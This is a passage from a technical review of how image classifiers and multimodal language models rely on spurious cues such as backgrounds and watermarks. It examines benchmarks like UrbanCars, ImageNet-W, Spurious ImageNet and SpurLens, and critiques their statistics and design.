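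*Spawrious* describes many-to-many correlations as significantly more challenging than one-to-one correlations in most cases. The medium and hard results fit this, but the easy ones do not. The two versions also differ in more than the structure of the correlation. The one-to-one training set includes exceptions on a shared background, whereas in the many-to-many set no breed appears with the other pair's backgrounds. Isolating the effect of the structure would require both versions to have the same share of exceptions and comparable backgrounds. The researchers also based the difficulty levels on the performance of standard training and offer no theoretical reason for the differences between them. With the ResNet-50, the medium level was harder than the hard one.

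Since each image has only one controlled cue, researchers can't use the dataset to test whether reliance on one cue depends on another. They could adapt its method of generating images for this purpose. The descriptions already include a time of day, so researchers could tie both the location and the time of day to the breed. The dataset's creators leave cues other than the background to future work.

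### The price of control

The designers of these datasets chose how strong to make each cue. Li and colleagues took the 95% figure from Waterbirds, not from data on where people photograph cars, and Kim and colleagues deliberately made MultiCelebA extremely unbalanced. The 69.2-point drop therefore measures how standard training handles two strong, independent cues, not how often a car classifier would fail on the road.

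The pictures in UrbanCars also differ from photographs in ways that may affect the result. The benchmark scales the second object in each picture to a quarter of the image's width, so a fire hydrant appears as large as a cow. Pasting can leave sharp edges and mismatched lighting, which may make the second object unusually easy to detect. A photograph of a cow behind a fence might influence the network less.

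Classes can also be unclear when a benchmark's images are composed. Li and colleagues sorted the 196 car models in Stanford Cars into urban and country by body type, yet their lists put the 2012 Aston Martin V8 Vantage coupe among the urban cars and its convertible version among the country cars. One odd assignment among 196 can't explain a drop of 69 points, but the designers made up the category "country car", and its boundary is less obvious than the one between a ski and a snorkel.

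The small number of classes limits which mistakes can occur. UrbanCars has only two classes, so if both cues in an image are uncommon, they favour the same wrong answer. In ImageNet, cues can favour different wrong classes. For example, snow might suggest "ski" while a row of trees suggests "howler monkey". Multi-Color MNIST allows such disagreements, because the left colour may suggest a three and the right colour a seven, but neither the in-distribution accuracy nor the four group accuracies show which digit the network chose.

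Designers can also test only the cues they think of. Unplanned cues are less of a problem in the backgrounds of UrbanCars, where Li and colleagues control how often each class appears with each type of scene, than hair length is in MultiCelebA. But a network that handles backgrounds and second objects well may still rely on something that the dataset never varies independently of the class. The same limit applies to core features, which most of these designs treat as a single feature. In *IMC*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) address this with a benchmark for classes that depend on several causes at once. Its six image and text datasets let researchers assess each cause separately, and *IMC* reports that existing training algorithms concentrate disproportionately on some of them.

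UrbanCars pairs backgrounds and objects at random within each class, so it can assign a separate accuracy drop to each cue. This independence is perhaps the least realistic part of the design. *Partition-and-Debias* (Li, Vo and Nakayama, 2023) examined the young and old faces in CelebA and found three attributes that could act as cues: gender, attractiveness and lipstick. Images with several of these cues outnumbered the others, which supports testing more than one. But lipstick and gender are hardly independent, even among people of the same age. Similarly, a person on skis is usually on snow. When one cue nearly always appears with the other in photographs, there may be too few exceptions to measure either drop.

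## Tests of separate cues in ImageNet classifiers

UrbanCars tests cues that its designers chose, but researchers can also test cues that networks have already learned from ImageNet. They can alter a single cue in existing photographs, as Li and colleagues did with a watermark, or collect photographs that show the cue without the object, as Neuhaus did for the Spurious ImageNet dataset.

### A watermark on cartons

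Many training photographs of the ImageNet class "carton" are watermarked with a line of Chinese characters across the middle. Li and colleagues found that GradCAM heatmaps of a ResNet-50 highlighted these characters when the network predicted "carton". The characters name a carton factory or a person to contact there, so the pictures probably came from suppliers' web pages. None of the 50 carton images in the validation set has such a watermark. The ResNet-50 classified 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% for all classes. The lower accuracy is consistent with the network relying on the watermark, but cartons may also be hard to recognise.

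To test the watermark directly, Li and colleagues created ImageNet-W. They printed the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times, in half-transparent white, across the middle of every validation image. They then calculated two gaps:

IN-W Gap = accuracy on all classes with the watermark − accuracy without it

Carton Gap = accuracy on cartons with the watermark − accuracy without it

A network that treats the watermark as a sign of a carton should have a negative IN-W Gap, because it mistakes other objects for cartons, and a positive Carton Gap. The ResNet-50's accuracy over all classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, an IN-W Gap of −26.7 percentage points. Its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, to 88%. The table compares it with four larger networks. The last column gives the average rise in the probability of "carton" over all validation images.

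| Network | ImageNet accuracy | IN-W Gap | Carton Gap | Rise in "carton" probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 | 7.56 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 | 0.82 |
| MAE, ViT-H/14 | 86.9% | −3.5 | +30 | 0.43 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 76.5% | −4.4 | +12 | 0.01 |
| CLIP, ViT-H/14 | 77.9% | −3.6 | +16 | 0.03 |

All four larger networks are transformers. MAE first learned to fill in hidden parts of images, and the CLIP models had no further training on ImageNet. The IN-W Gap averaged −10.7 points across all the networks that Li and colleagues list. That average depends on the choice of networks, because seven were ResNet-50s, which lost between 14.8 and 26.7 points, and none of the others lost more than 14.1.

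The IN-W Gap also includes errors that have nothing to do with cartons. If the ResNet-50 had confidently labeled every image it got wrong only after the watermark was added as "carton", the average probability of that class would have risen by about 27 points instead of 7.56. Much of the accuracy loss therefore probably comes from the text covering or disturbing the picture. Li and colleagues' trials with other texts support this. An Arabic watermark lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by 7.79 points but raised its accuracy on cartons by only 4 points, or two images. The Chinese numerals from one to six lowered overall accuracy by less (6.12 points) but raised accuracy on cartons by 22 points.

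Li and colleagues conclude that the presence of a watermark matters rather than its content. The visual pattern matters too, since the effect on cartons was strongest for dense Chinese characters and weakest for Arabic and the Latin alphabet. Li and colleagues chose the text for ImageNet-W partly because it produced the largest gaps, so −26.7 is closer to a worst case than to the effect of a typical watermark.

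The remaining effect in CLIP is smaller and less certain. A Carton Gap of 12 to 16 points means six to eight more correct cartons out of 50. Li and colleagues suggest that the effect arises because LAION, a public collection of captioned web images used to train some CLIP models, also contains watermarked cartons. In the two LAION-trained models they tested, the watermark raised the average probability of "carton" on carton images by 12 to 14 points. In the ViT-L/14 model in the table, which was trained on a different collection, the rise was only 1.75 points. The watermark seems to help CLIP recognize doubtful cartons, but it hardly changed the probability of "carton" on images of other objects.

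Later tests used other watermarks. *MiMu* (2025) gives each class its own, using copyright words such as "License" in one dataset and web addresses in another, to test whether a network connects the wording with the class. *SwordBench* prints the name of one class, such as "church", over photographs of another. In its test on ten classes, this lowered the accuracy of CLIP and SigLIP but not of DINOv2, which learns from images alone. *SwordBench* suggests that models trained to match images with text have learned to attend to written words. This would differ from the weakness in ImageNet-W, where the characters matter because they appeared with cartons in training.

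Adding a watermark leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged, so any change in accuracy must come from the watermark or the pixels it covers. But the other cues can hide its effect. A watermark that changes the predicted label for skis in a garage may not change it for skis shown with snow and a skier. Each gap also measures only one alteration, so the IN-W Gap cannot show whether a watermark does more harm when the background is also misleading. Cues did interact this way in UrbanCars, where two uncommon cues together lowered accuracy far more than the two separate drops would suggest.

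### Background and texture scores

Li and colleagues used ImageNet-W together with three older test sets. ImageNet-9 has nine broad classes, such as dog and bird, and places each object on the background of another photograph. Its score is the loss of accuracy when the backgrounds come from random classes instead of the object's own class. Stylized ImageNet repaints photographs in the style of paintings, which replaces their textures but keeps most of the outlines. ImageNet-R contains cartoons, paintings, toys and other renditions of 200 classes, and *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) uses it to test how reliance on texture affects accuracy on new kinds of image. For both Stylized ImageNet and ImageNet-R, the score is the loss of accuracy relative to ordinary photographs. Texture belongs to the object and so is not a spurious cue as defined here, although Li and colleagues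 count it as a shortcut.

A ResNet-50 with standard training lost 5.19 points on ImageNet-9, 69.43 on Stylized ImageNet and 56.22 on ImageNet-R. These drops partly reflect differences between the tests, so they don't show how much more the network relies on texture than on background. Stylized ImageNet repaints the whole photograph, including the object, while ImageNet-9 changes only the background. ImageNet-9 also uses broader classes, so a network that confuses two dog breeds still gets "dog" right. Even scores for the same cue can differ widely, as Fatima and colleagues found when they swapped backgrounds behind objects of different sizes.

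The two texture scores can also rank the same networks differently. Li and colleagues compared a transformer trained on ImageNet with one of the same design that was pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images and then given a new final layer. With pretraining, the drop in accuracy on ImageNet-R shrank from 50.36 to 19.79 points, but the drop on Stylized ImageNet grew from 62.60 to 67.33. Instagram presumably contains many drawings and toys, which would help with ImageNet-R regardless of how the network uses texture. Each score can be used to compare networks, but subtracting one score from another has no clear meaning.

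### Photographs of the cue without the object

Neuhaus used only unaltered photographs in Spurious ImageNet, such as one of a hummingbird feeder with no hummingbird. A classifier that relies on the feeder will still label that photograph "hummingbird".

To find the cues, Neuhaus started from the weighted features of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, as Salient ImageNet did. Instead of picking the single features with the largest average contribution, Neuhaus applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the combinations of features that vary most from image to image. The score of class k for an image x then splits into the contributions of these components:

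score of class k = Σ αₗ(x) + constant

Here αₗ(x) is the contribution of component l, and the constant is the same for every image. Bird feeders are visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images, and another 15% show part of one. A cue in so few images may add little to the average, but it makes those images differ from the rest of the class, so PCA can detect it. Salient ImageNet reports no spurious features for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, including "hummingbird".

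A component that responds to feeders might change the prediction only when a bird is also in the picture. Neuhaus therefore adjusted a plain grey image to raise the component's contribution as much as possible within a fixed limit on the changes. For the feeder component, the resulting image shows a feeder and no bird. For each class, Neuhaus did this for the 128 components with the greatest variance and kept the ten whose images the network assigned to the class most confidently.

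A machine-learning researcher then inspected these images, along with the five training photographs that most activated each component and their heatmaps. The researcher marked a component as spurious if the generated image mainly showed a feature other than the class object, the five photographs consistently contained that feature, and the heatmaps mostly highlighted areas outside the object. Labeling took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for ImageNet. Of the 337 components marked as spurious, 322 remained after a second person checked them, across 233 classes.

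Spurious ImageNet covers one cue for each of 100 classes, with 75 photographs per cue. Neuhaus ranked photographs from OpenImages, a collection of nine million, by the component's contribution. A photograph entered the dataset only if at least two of four ImageNet classifiers gave it the class label and two people agreed that it showed the cue but not the object.

The score for each class is an AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random validation image of the class gets a higher probability for that class than a random cue-only photograph does, with ties counted as half. Suppose a network's probabilities for the hummingbird class are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 on three hummingbird images, and 0.7 and 0.2 on two photographs of empty feeders. The hummingbird image has the higher value in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A network that doesn't rely on the cue should score 1, and one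 that ranks the two sets no better than chance scores 0.5.

An AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities. If a network gave every hummingbird a "hummingbird" probability of 0.9 and every feeder 0.6, the AUC would be a perfect 1, yet the network would label every feeder "hummingbird". A low AUC can also result from low probabilities for real hummingbirds rather than high ones for feeders.

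The adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a mean AUC of 0.630 over the 100 classes, compared with 0.851 for an ordinary ResNet-50. For some classes its AUC was well below 0.5, including 0.246 for "band aid" and 0.279 for "flagpole". In about three-quarters of the pairs for "band aid", the network gave a higher score for that class to the photograph without a band aid than to the one with it.

Since this network helped to select the photographs, its score could be unfairly low. But the adversarially trained network from Salient ImageNet, which was not used to select them, scored almost the same, 0.651. Neuhaus also collected ten photographs for each of three cues without using a network. The first network still labeled six of the ten feeder photographs "hummingbird", eight of the photographs of buildings and canals "gondola", and seven of the US flags "flagpole". The sample is small, but these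 results make it unlikely that the selection created the effect.

Two later projects reuse the dataset. *Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* (2024) trained an image generator to make pictures of only the spurious cues for six of the classes. These pictures misled four classifiers more often than Neuhaus's photographs did, except for "flagpole", partly because the training rewarded similarity to the spurious features. *SpurLens* (2025) applies the list of 100 classes to models that answer in text.

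### Larger pretraining sets

Neuhaus tested several network architectures trained on ImageNet alone, on the larger ImageNet-21k (roughly 21,000 classes), or on ImageNet-21k followed by fine-tuning on ImageNet. The table gives the mean AUC for three of these networks.

| Network | ImageNet only | ImageNet-21k, then fine-tuned | ImageNet-21k only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
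| ViT-B/16 | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |

Bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus are classes in ImageNet-21k, so training on it rewards a network for telling a feeder from a hummingbird. Fine-tuning undoes part of the gain in these three networks. One reason may be that the network must then choose among 1,000 classes that don't include "bird feeder", and "hummingbird" may be the closest. There are exceptions, such as Swin-L, whose mean AUC rose from 0.820 to 0.898 with fine-tuning.

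The number of pretraining images seems to matter less than what the labels distinguish. A ConvNeXt-L pretrained as a CLIP model on LAION-2B, which has about two billion captioned images, reached at most 0.879, below the 0.910 of the version pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Other CLIP models scored higher, up to 0.919. A high mean can also hide low scores on individual classes. Even after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, some fine-tuned networks scored as low as 0.5 on classes such as "bakery", "flagpole" and "wing".

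Comparisons with CLIP may make it look more robust than it is, because Neuhaus found the cues with a network trained on ImageNet. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* argues more generally that existing test sets capture the spurious features of ImageNet and may miss those in CLIP's own training data. It introduces CounterAnimal, a set of animal photographs grouped by background, to look for the spurious features in CLIP's data.

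### Cues that are not sufficient on their own

If a classifier predicts "hummingbird" for a photograph of an empty feeder, that is good evidence that the prediction doesn't require the bird, but weaker evidence about which part of the scene was responsible. OpenImages has few hummingbird feeders, so the hummingbird set also contains red flowers, which resemble parts of a feeder and activate the same component. The cue for "gondola" is a combination of houses and water, and a low AUC for that class does not show whether a network would predict "gondola" for a canal in open country or for the same houses on a dry street.

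The selection also excludes cues that work only in combination. Suppose snow alone gives "ski" a probability of 20%, a skier in summer also gives 20%, and the two together give 90%. Photographs of either cue alone would tend to fail the requirement that two of four classifiers predict the class. A cue can also raise the probability from 40% to 70% when skis are visible but have little effect when they are missing. Altering the cue in a photograph of skis would detect this effect, but collecting photographs of the cue without skis would not.

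### Separate concepts in every image

Hard ImageNet has no record of which cues appear in each photograph, and neither of those approaches provides one. Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, produce an approximate record automatically. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs each of a CLIP model's internal representations from a large set of units while keeping most of them inactive. Individual units then tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as sand, and their activity shows roughly where it is in the picture.

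For each class, *ConceptScope* estimates how much a concept matters by covering its region, and then by covering everything else:

alignment = ½ × (P(image) / P(image without the region) + P(region alone) / P(image))

P is CLIP's measure of how well the picture matches the class name, and both ratios are averaged over the images of the class. For example, if the match is 0.30 for the whole image, 0.20 without the region and 0.27 for the region alone, the alignment is ½ × (0.30/0.20 + 0.27/0.30) = 1.2. Concepts that score well above the average for the class are called "target" concepts and correspond roughly to core features. The others are "context" concepts, and a context concept is called a "bias" concept if its average activity in the class is more than one standard deviation above the mean for context concepts.

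In ImageNet, about 75% of the leatherback sea turtle images show a beach, and only 15% were taken underwater. Choi and Lim found an average of 2.45 bias concepts per class in the datasets they examined. This average depends on the threshold and describes the photographs, not how much any classifier relies on these concepts. It still supports the view that classes normally have several cues.

To relate the concepts to errors, Choi and Lim divided each class's validation images into four groups, according to whether the target and bias concepts were stronger or weaker than their training averages. The 34 classifiers they tested tended to do best when both concepts were strong, followed by when only the target was strong, then when only the bias was strong, and worst when both were weak. A weak target concept therefore reduced accuracy more than a weak bias concept did, but the groups come from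 ordinary photographs, and images with weak bias concepts may be unusual in other ways, such as lighting or viewpoint.

Because snow and skiers could have separate units, a researcher could use *ConceptScope* to search for ski photographs with one and not the other. The search would make some mistakes, since the units had an average F1 score of 0.72 in tests on six labeled datasets (a score of 1 would mean no missed or false detections). The regions are also on a grid of 16 × 16 cells, which is too coarse to outline a ski well. Even a perfect search would probably find few skiers without snow among the 50 validation images.

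## Tests of multimodal language models

A multimodal language model takes an image and a written question and answers in words. If asked whether a photograph of an empty slope contains a ski, the model can answer no, whereas an ImageNet classifier has to choose a label. The model can miss a ski that appears without its usual surroundings, or those surroundings can lead it to report a ski that is not there. Researchers call the second error object hallucination.

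*SpurLens* measures how a scene affects how often a model recognises an object that is present and how often it reports one that is absent. In its example, Meta's Llama-3.2 recognised a fire hydrant in 96% of street scenes that contained one, but in 83% of images that showed one in an unusual setting such as a warehouse. Among images without a hydrant, it reported one seven times as often in street scenes as in random images.

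### How SpurLens finds and scores a cue

Hard ImageNet needed people to judge what a network's features respond to. *SpurLens* gives most of this work to two other models:

1. GPT-4 lists 32 things that commonly appear in images of the object, then answers a series of filtering questions. These remove parts of the object, things that a detector cannot locate (such as sunlight) and things that nearly always accompany the object.
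2. OWLv2, a detector that can search for anything it is given a name for, looks for the remaining candidates in every image. An image's score for a candidate is the detector's highest confidence that it has found one, or zero if it finds none.
3. For each candidate, the researchers sort the images by score and keep the K highest and the K lowest.
4. The tested model answers three versions of the question "Is there a ski in the image?" for each of these images, with yes or no.
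5. The candidate with the largest difference between the two ends becomes the cue for that object and that model.

Perception accuracy (PA) is the share of "yes" answers when the object is present, and the hallucination rate (HR) is the share when it is absent. *The Curse of Multi-Modalities* (2024), a benchmark of false reports in models for images, video and sound, uses similar rates. The two gaps compare images with and without the cue:

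PA gap = P(yes | object, cue) − P(yes | object, no cue)

HR gap = P(yes | no object, cue) − P(yes | no object, no cue)

Llama-3.2 had its largest PA gap, 22 points, for dog sleds, with snow as the cue. Each end of the ranking gives 150 answers (K = 50 images, with three questions each), so the model answered "yes" 33 fewer times for the sleds without snow. Average accuracy would barely show this if few of the sled photographs lacked snow, as with the rare groups in Waterbirds.

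### The measured gaps

The researchers measured PA gaps on all 15 Hard ImageNet classes, the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet, and 79 of the 80 categories of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labeled objects. K was 50 for Hard ImageNet and Spurious ImageNet and 100 for COCO. Measuring HR gaps requires images without the object. The researchers took these from related COCO categories or, for Spurious ImageNet, from 5,000 random images of other classes. The table gives averages over the classes, in percentage points.

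| Model | PA gap, Hard ImageNet | PA gap, 100 ImageNet classes | PA gap, COCO | HR gap, 100 ImageNet classes | HR gap, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 5.9 | 6.7 | 15.2 | 11.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3.5 | 9.7 | 13.8 | 10.5 | 16.4 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.2 | 15.0 | 17.7 | 14.8 | 8.6 | 14.4 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 13.2 | 15.7 | 16.0 | 17.4 | 19.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.6 | 11.9 | 20.4 | 5.1 | 9.8 |

The researchers use separate cues for each model and warn against using the figures to compare models. They also report the increase in hallucination as a ratio, which can look more dramatic than the change in percentage points. On the ImageNet classes, for example, GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 0.2% to 5.2%, or 26-fold. The researchers claim at least an 18-fold increase for every model on these classes, but their figures for Qwen3.5 show only about a tenfold rise, from 1.9% to 18.8%.

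### The largest of many gaps

The largest gap in a list of candidates is sizeable even if no cue matters. If a model recognises an object in 95% of images, whatever surrounds it, the difference in recognition rate between two sets of 50 images has a standard error of √(2 × 0.95 × 0.05/50), or about 4.4 percentage points. The largest of 16 such differences averages 1.77 standard errors, or 7.7 points, and the largest of 32 averages 2.07, or 9.0 points. These estimates are rough because they treat the candidates as independent and the three answers for each image as a single answer.

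To measure the effect directly, the researchers sorted the images at random 16 times and took the largest PA gap. They averaged this gap over 16 repetitions of the procedure. They also calculated the gap for Hard ImageNet's original ranking.

| Model | Hard ImageNet, chosen cue | Hard ImageNet, random | Hard ImageNet, original ranking | COCO, chosen cue | COCO, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 5.9 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 15.2 | 8.7 |
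| Llama-3.2 | 15.0 | 8.5 | 12.1 | 14.8 | 8.6 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 13.2 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 16.0 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.6 | 9.1 | 6.3 | 20.4 | 10.6 |

*SpurLens* presents this comparison as evidence of a statistically significant signal. That is convincing for COCO, where every model's gap is at least six points above the random one, but for Qwen2-VL on Hard ImageNet the difference is only 0.6 points. With 32 random rankings instead of 16, the random gap would be about 6.2 points, more than the 5.9 measured. The right number of rankings is uncertain, because the filters remove some candidate cues and because related cues, such as snow and slopes, pick out many of the same images. Subtracting the random gap doesn't give the true size of the effect, since a single very strong cue would have the largest gap regardless of chance.

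The original ranking provides better evidence for Qwen2-VL. Moayeri and colleagues fixed it before anyone tested these models, so nobody chose it for its large gap, and the average gap expected by chance is zero. The gap averaged over 15 classes has a standard error of one to two points, so even 5.8 points is unlikely to be luck. Something about the low-ranked photographs makes the objects harder for the model to recognise, but it could be the object's size or position as well as the missing cues.

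A simple safeguard would be to choose the cue on half of the images and measure its gap on the other half. Hard ImageNet has about 1,270 training images per class, which is enough for both steps with K = 50. The researchers chose the cue and measured its gap on the same images. They used human review only to check the detector. People agreed with it on 93% of the COCO images they checked and 89% of the ImageNet ones. For 20 pairs of COCO objects and cues, gaps based on human labels had a correlation of 0.988 with the original gaps. This review would not reveal a gap that arose by chance, because people judged whether the cue was in the picture, not whether its effect would recur in new pictures.

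The HR gaps have no random baseline. If a model wrongly answered "yes" for 1% of images regardless of the cue, the largest of 16 differences with K = 50 would average about 3.5 points. Most of the measured gaps are well above that.

A second experiment avoided the problem by using the photographs in Spurious ImageNet, which Neuhaus had already collected to show a cue without its object. Qwen2-VL reported the absent object in 9.5% of them, compared with 1.1% of random ImageNet images. The figures were 11.0% and 2.1% for Llama-3.2, 12.5% and 2.2% for LLaVA-v1.6, and 3.2% and 0.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Random images differ from these photographs in more than the cue, but luck in choosing the cue can't explain the higher rates.

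False reports also occur without yes-or-no questions. When the researchers had Qwen2-VL describe COCO images in detail, it mentioned the absent object in 8.8% of the images with the cue and 1.4% of those without it.

### Results for the Hard ImageNet classes

The next table gives the largest PA gap and its cue for six of the 15 classes. The last column is for a newer OpenAI model, apparently GPT-5.5, which the paper's main text does not discuss.

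| Class | Qwen2-VL | Llama-3.2 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog sled | 2.0 (goggles) | 22.0 (snow) | 14.7 (goggles) | 13.3 (snow) |
| Ski | 2.0 (helmet) | 4.0 (chairlift) | 6.0 (goggles) | 6.0 (snow shovel) |
| Howler monkey | 2.0 (tree branch) | 23.3 (tree branch) | 12.0 (tree branch) | 9.3 (tree) |
| Hockey puck | 8.7 (goalie stick) | 12.0 (goalie stick) | 9.3 (ice surface) | 12.0 (ice rink) |
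| Horizontal bar | 10.0 (scoreboard) | 17.3 (foam pit) | 10.7 (rope) | 22.7 (foam pit) |
| Space bar | 4.0 (monitor stand) | 29.3 (printer) | 42.0 (screen) | 15.3 (printer) |

Qwen2-VL's gap was at most 2.0 points, or one photograph out of 50, in five of the 15 classes. For skis, no model's gap exceeded 6.0 points, which is within the range expected from chance. These models therefore seem to recognise visible skis about equally well with and without the cues tested. However, the test may not have included snow, because one filter removes anything that appears in nearly all images of the object. The filter keeps the two ends of the ranking different, but it can also remove the strongest cues.

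The results for skis change completely when the skis are removed. The researchers used Hard ImageNet's masks to delete the parts of each image that contained skis before the model processed it, as Kang and colleagues did with single tokens. They then compared images with strong and weak cues again. Goggles raised the share of "yes" answers by 56.7 points in Qwen2-VL and 62.7 in Llama-3.2, and a slope raised it by 66.0 in LLaVA-v1.6. At most rates of "yes" answers, chance might account for 18 points, so it does not explain these effects. The models can use skis when they are visible, but when they are missing, goggles or a slope is often enough to produce a "yes".

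The deletion itself may cause some of these errors. Across the 15 classes, Qwen2-VL reported the deleted object in 37.2% of the images with weak cues, compared with 0.5% of ordinary ImageNet images that had neither the object nor the cue. The researchers attribute the high rates to how unusual the altered images are. The remaining cues probably contribute too, since a dog sled photograph without snow still has dogs in it.

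### Cues that appear together

*SpurLens* ranks images by one candidate cue at a time and lets everything else vary, so it does not separate a cue's effect from the effects of whatever appears with it. For example, with the sled deleted, the cue with the largest gap for "dog sled" was a collar in all three models tested, at 33 to 45 points. The collar is usually on a dog, so the gap probably measures the effect of dogs. Likewise, GPT-4o-mini's 42-point gap for the space bar, where the cue was a computer screen, may have more to do with how much of the keyboard is visible. A photograph with a screen probably shows a whole keyboard, while one without a screen may be a close-up of a few keys.

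The detector scores every image for every candidate, so a researcher could use the scores to find images of dog sleds with dogs but no snow, as with the units in *ConceptScope*. The paper's check on the variety of Hard ImageNet tests cues only one at a time. It found at least seven candidates per class that were each present in at least 100 images and absent from at least 100 others. Two of those candidates may still nearly always appear together.

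The researchers isolated one cue, the background, by testing models on Waterbirds. A Qwen model classified 96.0% of landbirds correctly on land and 64.0% on water, while LLaVA recognised 59.3% of waterbirds on water and 13.2% on land. Because the birds were pasted onto the backgrounds, it is unlikely that anything else caused drops this large. But the question used the word "waterbird", which in everyday language could mean any bird on water, though the question also listed the species that count.

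### Multiple-choice benchmarks

*MM-SpuBench* (2024) uses 2,400 multiple-choice questions about real photographs that CLIP misclassified while still ranking the correct class fairly high. OpenAI's GPT-4V assigned each photograph one or two of nine types of spurious cue and wrote a question with one correct option and three misleading ones. For example, one photograph shows a boot in a bathroom. The question is what is standing on a surface next to some hygiene products. The correct option is footwear, and one of the misleading options is a container for liquids.

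GPT-4V answered 80.9% correctly, GPT-4o 78.0%, Claude 3 Opus 77.2% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 58.1%. Some small open models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The questions have no matching versions without the cue, so the scores don't show how many errors the cue caused. An unusual viewpoint or a confusing question would also lower the scores. The choice of images may also lower the scores of models such as LLaVA that process images with CLIP. Several of the nine cue types, including shape and texture, are not spurious cues as defined here. The benchmark labels the type of cue but does not vary two cues separately.

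*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares models' accuracy on matching images with and without a suspected spurious cue. Yang and colleagues started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of the errors to spurious correlations, and human reviewers accepted 194 of those. For each of the 194, an image generator made ten images with the suspected cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. Yang and colleagues kept the 124 questions on which the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more. One such error is describing a person walking with ski poles as skiing.

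With only ten pictures, a model can reach this threshold by chance. If its true accuracy were 80% in both sets, it would show a 30-point drop about 8% of the time. If the three models' errors were independent, at least one would show such a drop about 22% of the time, so roughly 42 of the 194 questions would pass by chance. Most of the 124 probably reflect real effects, but some may not.

| Model | Original questions | Generated images with the cue | Other questions from the same sources |
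|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1% | 42.9% | 78.8% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

The scores on the original questions are low partly because GPT-4o had already answered those questions incorrectly. The last column comes from different questions, so the gap between it and the other columns overstates the effect of the cues. The scores also may not apply to current models, since *SpurLens* is the only one of these benchmarks that includes a model from 2026.

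### Warnings and fine-tuning

*SpurLens* found that using the prompt to warn models about misleading cues did not close the gaps. When the prompt listed possible cues, Llama-3.2's false reports on images with the cue fell from 11.0% to 4.8%. But its accuracy on visible objects also fell, from 95.1% to 73.3% with the cue and from 84.7% to 63.2% without it. The PA gap hardly changed, so the warning seems to have made the model less likely to answer "yes" in general.

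Yang and colleagues had more success with multiple-choice questions, where a model's reluctance to answer "yes" matters less. Their warning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 42.9% to 58.1% on the generated images with the cue and lowered it by only about two percentage points on ordinary questions.

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated images with misleading cues and tested it on correlations that the fine-tuning had not covered. Accuracy on the original questions rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. They suggest that the model learned to attend more to the whole scene. It may also have learned to avoid the answer that the most prominent cue suggests, because that answer was always wrong in the fine-tuning questions. This could explain the drop on ordinary questions, where that answer is often right. Mixing ordinary questions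 into the fine-tuning data reduced the drop to about seven points, with 64.8% accuracy on the original questions.

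## Why several cues are harder to analyse than one

When cues appear together, such as a dog and its collar, the effect of one is easy to mistake for the effect of the other. Photographs that show one cue without the other may not exist, and ordinary accuracy figures can make cues seem to reinforce each other when their effects only add up.

### Rare and empty groups

Suppose each of K cues takes its common value in 95% of a class's images, as in UrbanCars, and the cues vary independently. Then all K cues take uncommon values in a fraction 0.05ᴷ of the images. The table applies this to a class with 1,300 training images, about the size of an ImageNet class.

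| Cues | All common | Exactly one uncommon | All uncommon | Expected number with all uncommon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% | 5% | 65 |
| 2 | 90.25% | 9.5% | 0.25% | 3.25 |
| 3 | 85.7% | 13.5% | 0.0125% | 0.16 |

With three cues, the class has an 85% chance of containing no image in which all three are uncommon. Collecting ten such images would take about 80,000 photographs of the class, compared with 4,000 for two cues and 200 for one.

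Extra cues also reduce how much a classifier gains from learning the object. In a task with two classes, a classifier that ignored the object and followed the majority of three cues would be right 99.3% of the time, compared with 95% for a single cue. The majority would be wrong on only about nine of the 1,300 images, and only those would push standard training towards using the object.

The shortage is worse in testing, because test sets are smaller. Skis and dog sleds share four cues (snow, people, trees and hills). If each cue is either present or absent, there are 16 combinations, or 240 groups across the 15 classes of Hard ImageNet. The 750 validation images would average about three per group, and many groups would be empty. Accuracy can't be measured on an empty group, so a benchmark's worst-group accuracy could leave out the hardest cases, and the score would not show it.

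The cues in real photographs are rarely independent, which changes these numbers. If snow and skiers were each missing from 5% of the 1,300 ski photographs, and always from the same ones, 65 photographs would lack both cues and none would lack only one.

### Cues that always appear together

A classifier might add w₁ to its score for "ski" when it detects snow and w₂ when it detects a skier. If every training photograph has both cues or neither, only the sum w₁ + w₂ affects the training error. The weights could be 4 and 0, 2 and 2, or 0 and 4, and the classifier would give the same answers on all of these photographs. For a skier standing on grass, however, the cues would add 0, 2 or 4 to the score, respectively. More photographs with both cues or neither would not show which weights the classifier had learned. Simplicity bias might favour snow, but that prediction would still need to be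 tested on the classifier.

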